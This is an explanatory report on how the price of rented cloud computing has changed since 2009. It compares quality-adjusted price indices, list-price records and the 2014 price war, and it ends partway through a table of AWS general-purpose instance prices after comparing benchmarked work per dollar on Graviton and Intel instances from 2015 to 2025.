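# Cloud computing prices since 2012 and whether performance per dollar has slowed

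## What does it mean for rented computing to get cheaper?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A provider owns the servers, and customers pay for a share of them by the hour or second. The largest provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its main rivals are Microsoft and Google. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018) reports that AWS has posted its prices on the web since 2009, and Microsoft and Google since 2014. The three economists recovered the early AWS price lists from archived web pages.

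Those lists alone don't show how fast computing gets cheaper, or whether it still does so at the pace of earlier decades, because the machines on them change as well as the prices. Two instances offered ten years apart may both cost $0.20 an hour but do very different amounts of work.

### What a customer rents

Cloud providers rent out instances, which are virtual computers with fixed amounts of processor, memory and network capacity that the provider's software allocates from a physical server. Instances come in families that share the same hardware. *Cloudspecs*, a 2026 survey of ten years of AWS hardware by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis, uses the i3 family as an example. It has six sizes, from large to 16xlarge. Price and hardware scale together, with network capacity as one exception, so a 2xlarge costs twice as much as an xlarge and has twice the cores, memory and storage. A dollar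 therefore buys the same number of cores at almost any size, and a researcher can usually track just one size per family.

The names follow rules that AWS gives in *Amazon EC2 instance type naming conventions* (EC2, or Elastic Compute Cloud, is the AWS service that rents out instances). In c7gn.xlarge, the c stands for compute-optimised, the 7 for the generation, the g for Graviton, which is Amazon's own processor, and the n for extra network capacity. The xlarge after the full stop is the size. Families such as c4, c5 and c7g are therefore successive generations of one product line, and most comparisons over time are within one such line. Steinert and colleagues counted 52 AWS instance types in 2015 and 1,057 in 2025.

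Providers state processor capacity in vCPUs, but the hardware behind a vCPU varies between instances. Many processor cores can run two streams of instructions, or threads, at the same time. On most instances with Intel or AMD processors, one vCPU is one thread. AWS's *CPU options for Amazon EC2 instances* gives the example of an m5.xlarge, which has four vCPUs but only two cores. On Graviton instances, a vCPU is a whole core. Two threads on one core share the same circuits. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum, they can sometimes do more together than a single core would, but less than two cores.

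The same answer includes an example of why comparing prices per vCPU can be misleading. A C6a instance with 16 vCPUs uses 8 physical cores, while a 16-vCPU instance of its direct successor, C7a, uses 16. Both run on AMD processors. In the later C8a family, each vCPU is also a whole core, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C8a instances*.

Google's vCPUs vary in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *CPU platforms*, a vCPU is one thread on most of the company's machine series and one core on several others, including the T2D. When Google launched the T2D in 2021, AnandTech's *Google Announces AMD Milan-based Cloud Instances* pointed out that comparing a 32-vCPU T2D with a 32-vCPU Intel machine from Microsoft meant comparing 32 cores with 16.

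How heavily a tester loads the machine also affects the result. AWS explains in *System Load and Compute Headroom* that Linux assigns work to idle cores first and runs two threads on a core only when every core is busy. Each thread then slows significantly. A benchmark that occupies half the vCPUs of an Intel instance would miss that slowdown and overstate the instance's performance. Steinert and colleagues avoided this by running their benchmarks on all available threads.

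A thread also doesn't represent a fixed amount of computing power, since processors improve from one generation to the next. Google's N1 machines can run on any of five Intel generations, from Sandy Bridge to Skylake. A customer may specify a minimum generation; otherwise the machine gets the default for its location, which can change. Clock speed isn't a reliable measure either, because a newer chip may do more work per cycle and outperform an older one with a faster clock. AWS once tried to solve the problem with its own unit, the EC2 Compute Unit, which the software vendor Virtana describes as an attempt to measure capacity consistently across different hardware. Byrne and colleagues used that unit to measure processor power.

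For these reasons, the price of a vCPU-hour is a poor guide to the cost of computing. A better guide is price-performance, the amount of work a dollar buys, measured by running a program.

### What a customer pays

The same instance has several prices. The on-demand price is the posted price without any commitment. Customers get a lower price if they commit for one or three years. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes two forms of commitment. A savings plan commits the customer to spending a certain amount per hour, and a reserved instance commits them to using a particular configuration. Spot instances are spare capacity sold at a discount, which the provider may take back at short notice. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Cost and Capacity Optimization* advertises discounts from the on-demand price of up to 72% for savings plans and up to 90% for spot instances, but these are maximums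 and a poor guide to what a typical customer saves.

Most studies nevertheless use on-demand prices. Byrne and colleagues did so partly because tracking every pricing scheme was beyond the scope of their paper. They suspected that prices under the different schemes move together, but left the question open. Steinert and colleagues argue that spot prices vary too much with short-term availability, and that discounts for commitment are broadly similar across instance types. If so, on-demand prices would overstate what customers pay by a similar factor across instance types, without distorting comparisons between them.

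This is a good argument for using on-demand prices to compare instances at one moment, but a weaker one for using them to measure a trend. If the typical discount grew from 30% to 50% over a decade, on-demand prices would not show the resulting fall in what customers pay, even if the discount were always the same across instance types.

On-demand prices also barely change when capacity is scarce. AWS has committed not to raise on-demand and savings-plan prices, and a spokesperson repeated this to ITPro in January 2026 (*AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*). When demand exceeds supply, customers may therefore find nothing to rent at the posted price. Something like this was happening by late 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the large blocks of committed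 capacity were mostly gone through 2027. He said AWS was still holding back capacity for on-demand customers, but users reported trouble getting even ordinary on-demand instances.

### Three ways for the cost to fall

Rented computing gets cheaper most simply when the provider cuts the price of an existing instance, which lowers the bill without the customer doing anything. Such cuts have become rare. Steinert and colleagues, whose data run to October 2025, state that AWS had not lowered the on-demand price of any instance since 2018. That claim is too broad for GPU instances, because ITPro reports cuts of up to 45% on some of them during 2025, but it fits the long periods without change in the price lists for ordinary processors.

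More often the provider introduces a better instance at a similar price. AWS did this around the start of 2014, when it replaced most of its existing instance types with new ones. Byrne and colleagues found that the new instances were much better and that their posted prices were roughly comparable with the old ones. The change is easy to miss on a plot of posted prices, but after correction for quality it was the largest quarterly fall in their 2009 to 2016 series for instances. Customers get the saving only if they move their software to the new instance. Those who stay on the old one keep paying its old price.

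The remaining way is to switch to a cheaper form of payment, such as from on-demand to a savings plan. Byrne and colleagues thought that many customers did so as they gained experience with the cloud. Such a customer's costs fall faster than the on-demand trend during the switch, then follow the trend again once it is complete. Renting fewer machines also lowers the bill, and AWS encourages customers to match what they rent to what they need, but this doesn't change the price of computing.

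Of these, only the price cut shows up directly in posted prices. A small invented example makes the point.

| | Old instance | New instance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price per hour | $0.20 | $0.21 | +5% |
| Benchmark score | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Price per 100 points of score, per hour | $0.20 | $0.162 | −19% |
| Points of score per dollar per hour | 500 | 619 | +24% |

The list price rises 5%, but the price per unit of work falls 19%. The last two rows of the table describe the same improvement, and their percentages differ only because one measures the fall in price per unit of work and the other measures the rise in work per dollar. Reports on this subject use both measures, so it helps to check which one a given figure refers to.

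If the customer now also takes a savings plan at 30% off, the new instance costs $0.147 an hour, or about $0.113 per 100 points, which is 43% less than at the start. But a customer who already had the 30% discount on the old instance was paying $0.14 per 100 points, so their cost still falls by 19%. Applying the same percentage discount to both instances lowers costs but doesn't change how fast they fall.

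Quality adjustment means correcting a price for changes in what the product can do. The most direct method is to divide the price by a benchmark score, as Steinert and colleagues do with SPECint, a standard set of programs for testing processors. Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate price changes over time from the effects of processor power, memory and storage. Neither method gives a number that is correct for everybody. A program that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory may gain little from a processor that scores 30% higher, so the new instance in the example could be hardly any cheaper than the old one for someone running it.

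A customer's bill can also rise while the posted price stays the same. In August 2026 the French provider OVHcloud said it would not directly change its public cloud prices but would change how it bills, which could add up to 22% to customers' costs, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (2026).

### Dollars, inflation and doubling times

A nominal price is the number of dollars charged. A real price is adjusted for inflation, because a dollar buys less over time. If an instance stays at $0.20 an hour for eight years while prices in general rise by 3% a year, its nominal price is unchanged, but its real price falls by 21%. Both Byrne et al. and Steinert et al. start from posted dollar prices, so their rates are nominal.

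To compare rates from different studies one needs a common scale. Let g be the yearly gain in price-performance and d the yearly fall in the price of a unit of work, both as fractions. Then:

- 1 + g = 1 / (1 − d)
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- time to a tenfold gain in years = ln 10 / ln(1 + g), which is 3.32 times the doubling time

If a study reports only a total gain, the doubling time is the number of years multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the gain. A threefold gain in ten years, for example, means a doubling time of 10 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 6.3 years.

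| Gain in price-performance | Doubling time | Yearly gain (g) | Yearly fall in price per unit of work (d) | Time to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times in 4 years | 1.2 years | 77.8% | 43.8% | 4 years |
| 32 times in 10 years | 2 years | 41.4% | 29.3% | 6.6 years |
| 3 times in 10 years | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 10.4% | 21 years |
| 2 times in 10 years | 10 years | 7.2% | 6.7% | 33 years |

Inflation matters more in the lower rows. With general inflation of 3% a year, converting from nominal to real prices shortens a doubling time of 2 years only slightly, to 1.8 years, but shortens one of 6.3 years to 5.0.

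Cloud prices do not fall at the steady rate that all of these formulas assume. Byrne and colleagues found no change in most quarters and large drops in a few. A yearly rate is therefore an average between two dates, and moving either date past a large drop can change it a lot.

### Slower than what?

One baseline for judging whether improvement has slowed is the earlier trend in hardware, and by that standard the slowdown is severe. For decades chipmakers fitted more transistors into the same area, the trend known as Moore's law, and ran them at higher clock speeds. Steinert and colleagues estimate that together these changes doubled processor performance per dollar roughly every two years, a 32-fold increase over a decade. For AWS instances, they measured an increase of about 3 times between 2015 and 2025, and closer to 2 times without Graviton.

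The standard is also hard to meet, because a rental price covers memory, networking, electricity, buildings and the provider's profit as well as the processor. Even if processor performance per dollar had kept doubling every two years, a dollar of rent would not have bought twice the work unless the other costs had fallen as fast.

The other baseline is how fast cloud prices fell in the past. Byrne and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices of AWS instances fell by about 5% a year from 2009 to 2013 and by 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016. At those rates, performance per dollar doubles in 13.5 and 6.2 years, respectively. A threefold gain in a decade is equivalent to prices falling by 10.4% a year, which is about twice the earlier rate and almost the same as the later one, so there is no slowdown relative to this baseline.

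The close match between 10.4% and 10.5% is probably partly a coincidence. Steinert and colleagues measured the speed of compute-optimised instances. Byrne and colleagues instead adjusted prices for the listed features of many kinds of instance, which they weighted equally because they had no sales figures. Their later period also lasts only three years and begins with the largest drop in the series.

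## How far did cloud prices fall up to 2017?

After allowing for better hardware, the price of computing on AWS roughly halved between early 2009 and the end of 2016. More than 40% of that fall came in one quarter, at the start of 2014. Both figures come from Byrne and colleagues' price index, the most detailed measurement of the period. Other estimates made at the time range from a halving every two or three years to no fall at all, mostly because they tracked different products over different periods.

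### Building the AWS index

The three economists used the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, to collect AWS's on-demand prices for each quarter from 2009 to 2016, along with each instance's processor power, memory and disk space. AWS offered 55 configurations over those years. The economists recorded up to six prices per configuration each quarter, one for each combination of three American regions (Virginia, California and Oregon) and two operating systems (Linux and Windows), which gave them 4,079 observations in total.

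A plain average of these prices would mean little. If AWS added several very large instances in one quarter, the average would rise although nothing had become more expensive. The economists therefore estimated how much each feature adds to the price, and then how much less an instance with the same features cost than in the quarter before. This is the hedonic method. For every pair of neighbouring quarters they ran the following regression:

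ln(Pᵢₜ) = α + Σₖ βₖXₖᵢₜ + δD2ₜ + εᵢₜ

- Pᵢₜ is the hourly price of instance i in quarter t. Because the equation uses its natural logarithm, the coefficients translate into percentage changes.
- α is a constant that sets the general level of prices.
- Xₖᵢₜ is the value of feature k for that instance. Processor power, memory and disk space enter as logarithms. The remaining features are yes-or-no variables with the value 1 or 0: a solid-state disk, a 64-bit processor, Linux, the Oregon region and the California region.
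- βₖ is the effect of feature k on the price.
- D2ₜ is 1 if the price comes from the later of the two quarters and 0 if it comes from the earlier one.
- δ is the change in the logarithm of the price between the two quarters for instances with the same features. This is the number the index needs.
- εᵢₜ is the error term, the part of the price that the features don't explain.

The figures for processor power are in EC2 Compute Units (ECUs). According to *Why the cost of cloud computing is dropping dramatically* (Supernor, 2018), AWS at one point defined one ECU as the power of a 1 GHz processor from around 2007.

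The features account for at least 91% of the variation in prices in every regression. Based on the median coefficients across the 31 regressions, an instance with twice the memory cost about 55% more, while one with twice the processor power cost about 16% more. Linux instances were about 29% cheaper than Windows ones, for which AWS has to pay a licence fee. Instances in California cost about 14% more than those in Virginia. The disk coefficient often has the wrong sign, implying that more disk space made an instance cheaper. This may be partly because AWS began to charge separately for disks on some instances, and the economists then recorded those instances as having no disk space.

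The economists ran a separate regression for each pair of quarters, which lets the effect of memory on price change over time, whereas a single regression over all eight years would have held it constant. The resulting estimates are noisy, with the memory coefficient ranging from −0.74 to 0.85. Longer windows would have given steadier coefficients, but the economists preferred quarters because AWS changed its prices rarely and by large amounts, and they wanted to isolate the moment of each change.

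The last step was to chain the results into an index that starts at 100 in the first quarter of 2009. Each δ, after a small correction for the conversion from logarithms, gives the percentage change from one quarter to the next, which is applied to the previous quarter's level. In the first quarter of 2014, for instance, a change of −28.0% took the index from 77.95 to 56.15.

To see how the index treats new products, suppose AWS has ten instances, leaves their prices alone, and adds ten new ones that cost 20% less than the old ones would with the same features. The regression in effect compares the average of all twenty with the average of the original ten, so the index falls by about 11%. If AWS later withdraws the old instances, the index falls by about 11% again, for a total fall of 20%. A customer who switched on the first day saved 20% immediately, while one who kept using an old instance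 saved nothing. While AWS lists both sets, the index falls by an amount between these two, which depends on how many old and new instances are listed, not on how many customers use them.

### Results and a discrepancy

The price didn't change in 20 of the 31 quarterly comparisons, fell in eight and rose slightly in three. The two largest falls, 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2016, make up about two-thirds of the total decline. Byrne and colleagues report an average fall of about 7% a year over the whole period, and of about 5% and 10.5% a year for the two shorter periods.

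However, two of the three average annual declines don't match the index in the same table. The index falls from 100 to 48.72 in seven and three-quarter years, which is 8.9% a year, but the table lists 6.9%. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2016, the index falls by 14.5% a year, but the table lists 10.5%. Only the average for 2009 to 2013 matches the index. Byrne and colleagues printed the same figures in their 2018 working paper and their 2021 book chapter.

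| Period | Yearly fall as published | Doubling time | Yearly fall calculated from the index | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2009 to end of 2016 | about 7% | 9.5 years | 8.9% | 7.5 years |
| Start of 2009 to end of 2013 | about 5% | 13.5 years | 5.1% | 13.2 years |
| End of 2013 to end of 2016 | 10.5% | 6.2 years | 14.5% | 4.4 years |
| First quarter of 2014 to end of 2016 | not published | – | 5.0% | 13.4 years |

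The last row leaves out the drop of early 2014. Without it, prices fell no faster in the later years than in the earlier ones. It is therefore more accurate to say that the index fell about 5% a year, apart from one very large drop, than that it fell slowly at first and quickly later.

The discrepancy also affects the comparison with the following decade. Steinert and colleagues' results for 2015 to 2025 imply a rate of 10.4% a year, which is a little faster than the 8.9% for 2009 to 2016 but much slower than the 14.5% for 2014 to 2016. The longer period is the fairer baseline, because any three-year window that starts with the largest drop on record will give a high rate.

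The dates of the smaller price drops are less certain than they appear in the table. Each regression from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2015 has exactly 440 observations, and the index doesn't change over that period. Yet AWS was selling at least one newer instance, the c4.8xlarge, by about April 2015. New instance types apparently weren't added to the data until 2016, so some of the 13% fall in the first quarter of that year probably happened in 2015. This would move part of the fall a few quarters earlier without changing the total.

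### The price war of 2014

The 28% drop probably reflects both the new instance types of early 2014 and cuts in posted prices. Byrne and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Atomic Inc's *Does Amazon Web Services Pricing Follow Moore's Law?* lists the m3.medium, a general-purpose instance with one vCPU, at $0.113 an hour in December 2013 and $0.070 a year later, a cut of 38%.

Other AWS products became cheaper at almost the same time. In the first quarter of 2014, AWS cut the monthly price of storage by 65% for a customer's first terabyte and by 36% for the largest volumes. The economists' index for AWS database instances fell by 41% in the second quarter. Better processors can't explain cheaper disk space, so price falls for all three products within six months look like a business decision.

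Byrne and colleagues suspect, based only on the timing, that AWS was responding to Microsoft and Google, whose first posted prices they date to early and late 2014, respectively.

Press reports from the time support this, though they date the start of the competition earlier. Channel Futures' *As Cloud Competitors Keep Cutting Prices, Questions About How Much Total Savings* reports that the three large providers cut virtual machine prices about every six months around 2013. *Bezos' Law*, a blog post from May 2014, quotes an article that credits Google with announcing deep cuts first, so Google was competing on price months before its earliest price page in the economists' data. IT Business Edge's *Cloud Pricing and the Validity of ‘Bezos’ Law’* called the contest a race to the bottom, in which smaller regional providers had to match the cuts or close. According to Channel Futures, one small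 rival, ProfitBricks, dismissed the contest as a "fake cloud price war".

Price cuts had slowed by 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Redmonk analyzes the cost of the cloud* (2016) reports on a comparison of providers by Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk, who found that constant price cuts seemed to have ended. Most providers were keeping to one price point instead of trying to be the cheapest, with Google the exception. Darrow's *The Era of Cloud Price Discounts Is Fading* (2016) reports that Deutsche Bank analysts came to a similar view. They found that frequent cuts had peaked in early 2014 and that AWS's prices for basic services had fallen by 10% to 20% a year since 2014. That range covers more than instances, but it includes the AWS index's fall of 14.5% a year when the 2014 drop is counted.

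### What the index leaves out

The index weights every observation equally because sales figures are unavailable, and the resulting error could go in either direction. A new instance counts in full as soon as it is listed, when few customers have moved to it, and an old one counts until AWS withdraws it, even if hardly anyone still rents it.

Changes in discounts, which on-demand prices miss, can also be large. The analyst firm 451 Research found that the average discount in its own price benchmark jumped from 29% to 38% in late 2017, mainly because of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. At the same list price, a customer with the average discount would have paid 62 cents per dollar instead of 71, a saving of 13%. The AWS index ends before this change, so the saving can't be used to correct the index, but it is as large as the index's second-largest fall.

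Finally, the data come only from AWS. Byrne and colleagues believe that AWS broadly represents the market, but say that work on other providers is needed to confirm this.

### A faster fall in Britain

A British index shows a much steeper decline in AWS's prices. Coyle and Nguyen (2018), in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, built price indices for cloud services in the United Kingdom and found significant falls both before and after adjusting for quality. Coyle (2019), in *Statistics for the Digital Age*, reports that AWS's compute prices fell by 72% before adjustment and 83% after it over 35 quarters, from early 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, or about 14% and 18% a year. At 18% a year, price-performance doubles in about three and a half years, twice as fast as in the American index.

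Coyle also notes that the quality adjustment made a difference only from the first quarter of 2014. This agrees with the American index, but both rely on AWS's price lists, so they aren't independent. The adjustment added 25 percentage points to the fall for Windows instances, compared with 11 for the main series. Posted prices for Google's compute products showed a similar trend.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between the British and American estimates. For the British series, Coyle and Nguyen divided the prices of AWS's large and xlarge instances by their ECU ratings, so an instance with twice the processor power at the same price counts as half as expensive. In the American regressions, doubling the processor power adds only about 16% to the price at the median, so the same improvement would count as a fall of about 14%. The British series also follows a few popular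 sizes and runs almost two years longer, which brings in the instances that AWS released in late 2017. The American series averages over all listed instances.

The better method depends on what someone wants to know. The American index values features at the prices AWS charges for them, and AWS charged more for memory than for speed. Customers whose programs' running time depends mostly on the processor therefore gained more than that index shows, and dividing price by processor power better measures the work a dollar bought them.

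This makes the earlier baseline for a slowdown less certain. Steinert and colleagues also divide performance by price, so their figure of 10.4% a year for the decade to 2025 is closer in method to the British 18% than to the American 8.9%. Compared with the British figure, improvement slowed, but the comparison is rough because the two periods overlap by more than three years and ECU ratings differ from benchmark scores.

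Economists built these indexes partly because cloud prices affect official statistics. In a later article, *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics*, Coyle and Nguyen (2020) point out that the deflators used in official statistics to convert spending into quantities did not capture the fall in cloud prices. If the price per unit falls and the deflator doesn't, official figures understate how much computing businesses use.

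### Three simple price records

Most people who argued about cloud prices at the time compared an instance's price on two dates rather than building an index. Three such comparisons cover most of the period, with annual price declines ranging from about 9% to 27%.

The price of the medium AWS instance fell most steeply. Atomic Inc followed an instance with one vCPU and 3.75 GiB of memory, first as the m1.medium and from 2013 as the m3.medium. Its December price was $0.16 in 2011, $0.13 in 2012, $0.113 in 2013 and $0.070 in 2014. From 2012 to 2014 the price fell by 46%, or 27% a year. The hardware also improved, as the processor's clock speed rose from 2.0 to 2.5 GHz and solid-state disks replaced hard drives.

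Atomic Inc concluded that a 56% price fall in three years was impressive but somewhat slower than Moore's law, which it took to mean that prices halve every 18 or 24 months. This conclusion is slightly too pessimistic on its own numbers. If a 25% higher clock speed meant 25% more work, the price per unit of work fell by 65% in three years, or by half every two years. But clock speed is an unreliable guide to performance, and over a third of the fall in the posted price came before the cuts of 2014.

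The price of Google's n1-standard-8, a general-purpose machine with eight vCPUs, fell far more slowly. Kapwing, an online video editing company, traced it through the Internet Archive in *Cloud costs aren't actually dropping dramatically*. The machine cost $0.504 an hour in November 2014 and March 2015, $0.40 in January 2016, and $0.38 in January 2018. That is a fall of 25% in total, or about 9% a year, and most of it happened in 2015. From 2016 to 2018 the price fell by only 5%, a rate at which it would take 27 years to halve.

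Even the 5% depended on location. The $0.38 was the price in Iowa, Google's default region at the time, and the same machine cost $0.425 in Northern Virginia. The processor behind an N1 machine also varies, so a customer in 2018 may have received a faster chip than one in 2014. Kapwing's comparison would not reflect any such gain.

The remaining record covers prices for customers who commit for three years and pay in advance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives two such prices in its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). Both are for the same instance type, the c4.8xlarge, a large compute-optimised AWS instance. The price fell from $1.17 an hour in about April 2015 to $0.621 in October 2017, a drop of 47% in two and a half years, or about 22% a year.

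The AWS index fell by only 13% between the first quarter of 2015 and the end of 2016. The prepaid price of one instance fell by 47% over roughly the same period plus most of 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the economists' impression that prices under the different schemes move together. AWS may have made its three-year terms more generous or cut the price of this instance more than others, but two prices for one instance aren't enough to tell. AI Impacts drew no trend from the two prices and put them in a footnote, because it had found the cloud to be around a hundred times more expensive than other ways of buying raw computing.

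### The dispute over "dramatic" price cuts

In the spring of 2014, Greg O'Connor proposed that the price of a unit of cloud computing power halves about every three years, a fall of 20.6% a year. He presented this as a cloud equivalent of Moore's law and named it Bezos's law, after Amazon's chief executive at the time. He derived it from AWS's public prices between May 2008 and April 2014 (Rosenberger, 2014, *What Does Bezos’s Law Mean for Your Data Center?*).

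O'Connor had a commercial interest in the claim. Kiernan (2014), in *Forget Moore's Law in cloud. Meet Bezos’ Law*, identifies him as the founder of AppZero, which sold software for migrating Windows servers. insideHPC's *How Bezo’s Law Will Drive Migration to the Cloud* (2014) quotes his conclusion that, if the law was right, most enterprises should give up their data centres and move to the public cloud. His end date, April 2014, also favoured the claim because it came just after the largest cuts in the history of the service. According to *Bezos' Law*, those cuts prompted him to write.

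The AWS index can be used to test Bezos's law and the effect of its end date. The index fell by 5.1% a year from the start of 2009 to the end of 2013. Adding one more quarter, which includes the drop of early 2014, raises the rate to 10.9% a year. That is still only about half the law's rate, though O'Connor started a year earlier and didn't adjust for quality as the economists did. The law was less accurate from the first quarter of 2014 to the end of 2016, when it would have predicted a fall of 47% and the index fell by 13%.

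By then, many people besides O'Connor believed that prices were falling rapidly. Kapwing quotes the investor Nathan Benaich, who wrote that the costs of compute and storage were "both plummeting by orders of magnitude". Even NBER's summary of the economists' own work, *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), uses similar language, but its example is storage, whose price fell by 25% a year from 2014 to 2016. Compute prices fell much more slowly.

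Kapwing's founder had believed the claim as well, and checked it after a month of high bills. Besides the n1-standard-8, the resulting article covers several prices that hadn't changed. Google charged the same for storage ($0.026 per gigabyte) and data transfer ($0.12 per gigabyte) in January 2018 as in December 2014. DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, still charged $20 a month for its plan with two cores and 2 GB of memory, as it had in January 2014. AWS had last cut prices in the United States in November 2016, by around 5% and only in Northern Virginia. Kapwing concluded that costs had dropped a little, but not nearly enough to support a new wave of startups.

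Kapwing's article includes evidence against its own case. It quotes a statement from Vidme, a video-sharing site that closed, saying that prices had fallen dramatically but that its total costs had still outgrown its revenue. The article cites the closure as a sign that startups betting on cheaper infrastructure were in trouble.

Supernor replied within weeks, in a guest article for App Developer Magazine. He argued that tracking one fixed instance misses most of the improvement on AWS, which comes through new generations. He tracked the "large" size of AWS's general-purpose line from the m1.large of 2007 to the m5.large of November 2017. The two have similar memory and the same number of vCPUs, but their ECU ratings are 4 and 10. The price of that size fell by an average of 58% per three-year span, faster than the rate in Bezos's law, and that figure leaves out the gain in processor power.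 (He wrote 58% "per year", which must be a slip, since he was averaging three-year reductions.) He also found that AWS had stopped lowering the prices of its older generations. A customer still on an m3.large could save 39% by switching to the m5.large, a change that took him 55 seconds.

The table puts these records on one scale. The last column gives the time the price would take to halve at the same rate. Where the price is adjusted for quality, this equals the doubling time of price-performance.

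| Record | Dates | Change in price | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium AWS instance, on-demand | Dec 2012 – Dec 2014 | −46% | 27% | 2.2 years |
| AWS c4.8xlarge, three years prepaid | Apr 2015 – Oct 2017 | −47% | 22% | 2.7 years |
| Bezos's law | claim based on 2008 – 2014 | −50% in 3 years | 21% | 3 years |
| AWS in the UK, quality-adjusted | 2010 – 2018 | −83% | 18% | 3.4 years |
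| AWS in the US, quality-adjusted | early 2009 – end of 2016 | −51% | 8.9% | 7.5 years |
| Google n1-standard-8 | Nov 2014 – Jan 2018 | −25% | 9% | about 8 years |
| AWS in the US, quality-adjusted | early 2014 – end of 2016 | −13% | 5.0% | 13 years |
| Google n1-standard-8 | Jan 2016 – Jan 2018 | −5% | 2.5% | 27 years |
| DigitalOcean 2 GB plan | Jan 2014 – Jan 2018 | none | 0% | – |

Much of the spread comes from the dates each record covers. The record of the medium AWS instance includes the price war. Kapwing's record of Google begins in November 2014, the date of the earliest copy of the page in the Internet Archive, so it misses the spring cuts and the steepest price declines of the decade. The price of the medium AWS instance fell by 16% a year in the two years before December 2013, and by 38% in the year after.

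The choice of product matters as much. Kapwing and Supernor wrote in the same month, and their price data don't contradict each other. Google had kept the same machine type on its list for years, so a customer could get a lower price only if Google cut it. AWS kept old instances at old prices and added better ones alongside them. An AWS customer who checked only the m3.large in those years would have agreed with Kapwing, while one who always moved to the newest generation would have sided with Supernor.

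The two sides also meant different things by "dramatic". Supernor was satisfied with a halving every three years, while Kapwing was looking for the tenfold drop that investors had described. A tenfold fall takes ten years at the pace of Bezos's law and 25 years at the 8.9% a year of the American index. The largest fall in any of these records was in Britain, where the price of a unit of processor power dropped 83%, to about a sixth of its starting level, in just under nine years.

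## How much more CPU work does a dollar rent than in 2015?

On AWS, a dollar rented about three times as much processor work in 2025 as in 2015 for customers who moved to Amazon's own Graviton processors, and about twice as much for those who stayed with Intel or AMD. Both figures come from Steinert and colleagues, who ran the same programs on successive generations of instances. The studies of the years up to 2017 relied only on list prices and published specifications.

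### Measuring ten years of instances

AWS publishes most hardware specifications through one interface, prices through another, and some disk speeds only on a web page. Steinert and colleagues extended an open-source program that collects this information, added each instance's release date, and built a database of what AWS offered as of October 2025. Their main analysis covers 742 instances in 98 families. It excludes instances with accelerators, as well as the burstable and flex types, whose customers share processor capacity. They used on-demand prices in Northern Virginia, AWS's largest region and often its cheapest.

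To measure speed, they took the 2xlarge size of the compute-optimised families, from the c4 of 2015 to the c8i and c8g, and ran three benchmarks on it:

- SPECint 2017 is a collection of programs that work mostly with whole numbers, including a compiler, a file compressor and a chess engine. The score compares the time a machine needs with the time a reference machine needs.
- TPC-H measures analytical queries, such as adding up sales across large tables. The researchers ran it on Umbra, a research database system, with about 10 GB of data.
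- TPC-C measures large numbers of small transactions, such as the orders and payments of a wholesaler. They ran it on LeanStore, a storage engine for databases, with data for 25 imaginary warehouses.

Both database tests kept all their data in memory, so disk speed had no effect on the results. The researchers divided each result by the instance's hourly price and set the c4's value to 1. A value of 3 means three times as much work per dollar as on the c4.

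### Three times with Graviton, two without

The threefold and twofold gains, measured with SPECint, correspond to doubling times of 6.3 and 10 years. They imply that the best Graviton instance does roughly 50% more SPECint work per dollar than the best Intel or AMD one.

The database tests improved less, by 2 to 2.5 times, so work per dollar took 7.6 to 10 years to double. Steinert and colleagues suspect these programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or cache, and that these delays have improved less than processor speed. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, SPECint overstates the gain for many business applications, because databases are among the most common programs companies run in the cloud.

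Database Architects' *AWS EC2 Hardware Trends* (2021), an earlier blog post that covers only Intel machines, found even less improvement for them than the later study did, with the cost of compute barely changing between 2015 and 2021. The post appears to count listed processors instead of running benchmarks, in which case it would miss any gain from faster cores. Both it and the later study attribute the savings to cheaper AMD and ARM instances, which AWS offered while keeping its Intel prices fixed.

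More than half of the instance types that AWS has released since 2024 use Graviton, and according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), it accounts for more than half of the processor capacity that AWS added over the past three years. To benefit, customers need software that runs on ARM processors. Many programs only need recompiling, but a company that depends on a supplier's Intel-only software can't switch by itself.

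The gain from switching from Intel to Graviton, about 50% on top of the general improvement, also comes only once. After that, a customer gains only as much as each Graviton generation improves on the last. The threefold figure is therefore a poor guide to the next ten years unless another switch of this kind becomes available.

### The price of one size since 2017

Work per dollar depends on the instance's speed and what AWS charges for it. Price can be compared separately using the general-purpose 2xlarge, which has had eight vCPUs and 32 GiB of memory in every generation since the m5 of November 2017.

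| 2xlarge instance | Processor | Price per hour | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5 | Intel | $0.384 | – |
| m6i | Intel | $0.384 | none |
| m7i | Intel | about $0.403 | +5% |
| m8i | Intel | $0.4234 | +5% |
| m6g | Graviton2 | $0.308 | – |
| m8g | Graviton4 | $0.359 | +17% (two generations) |
| m9g | Graviton5 | $0.391 | +9% |

The Intel prices are for Northern Virginia in 2026 and come from the cost calculator Holori's *AWS m5.2xlarge Price*, *AWS m6i.2xlarge Price* and *AWS m8i.2xlarge Price*. The first two match AWS's *Select the right instance type for Windows*, which lists the half-size m5.xlarge and m6i.xlarge at $0.192 each. The prices for the two newest Graviton generations come from Classmethod's *EC2 M9g instances (Graviton5) are now GA* (2026), which took every price directly from AWS's pricing interface in June 2026. The m6g price is four times the $0.077 that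 MGT-Commerce's *Amazon Web Services* gives for the m6g.large.

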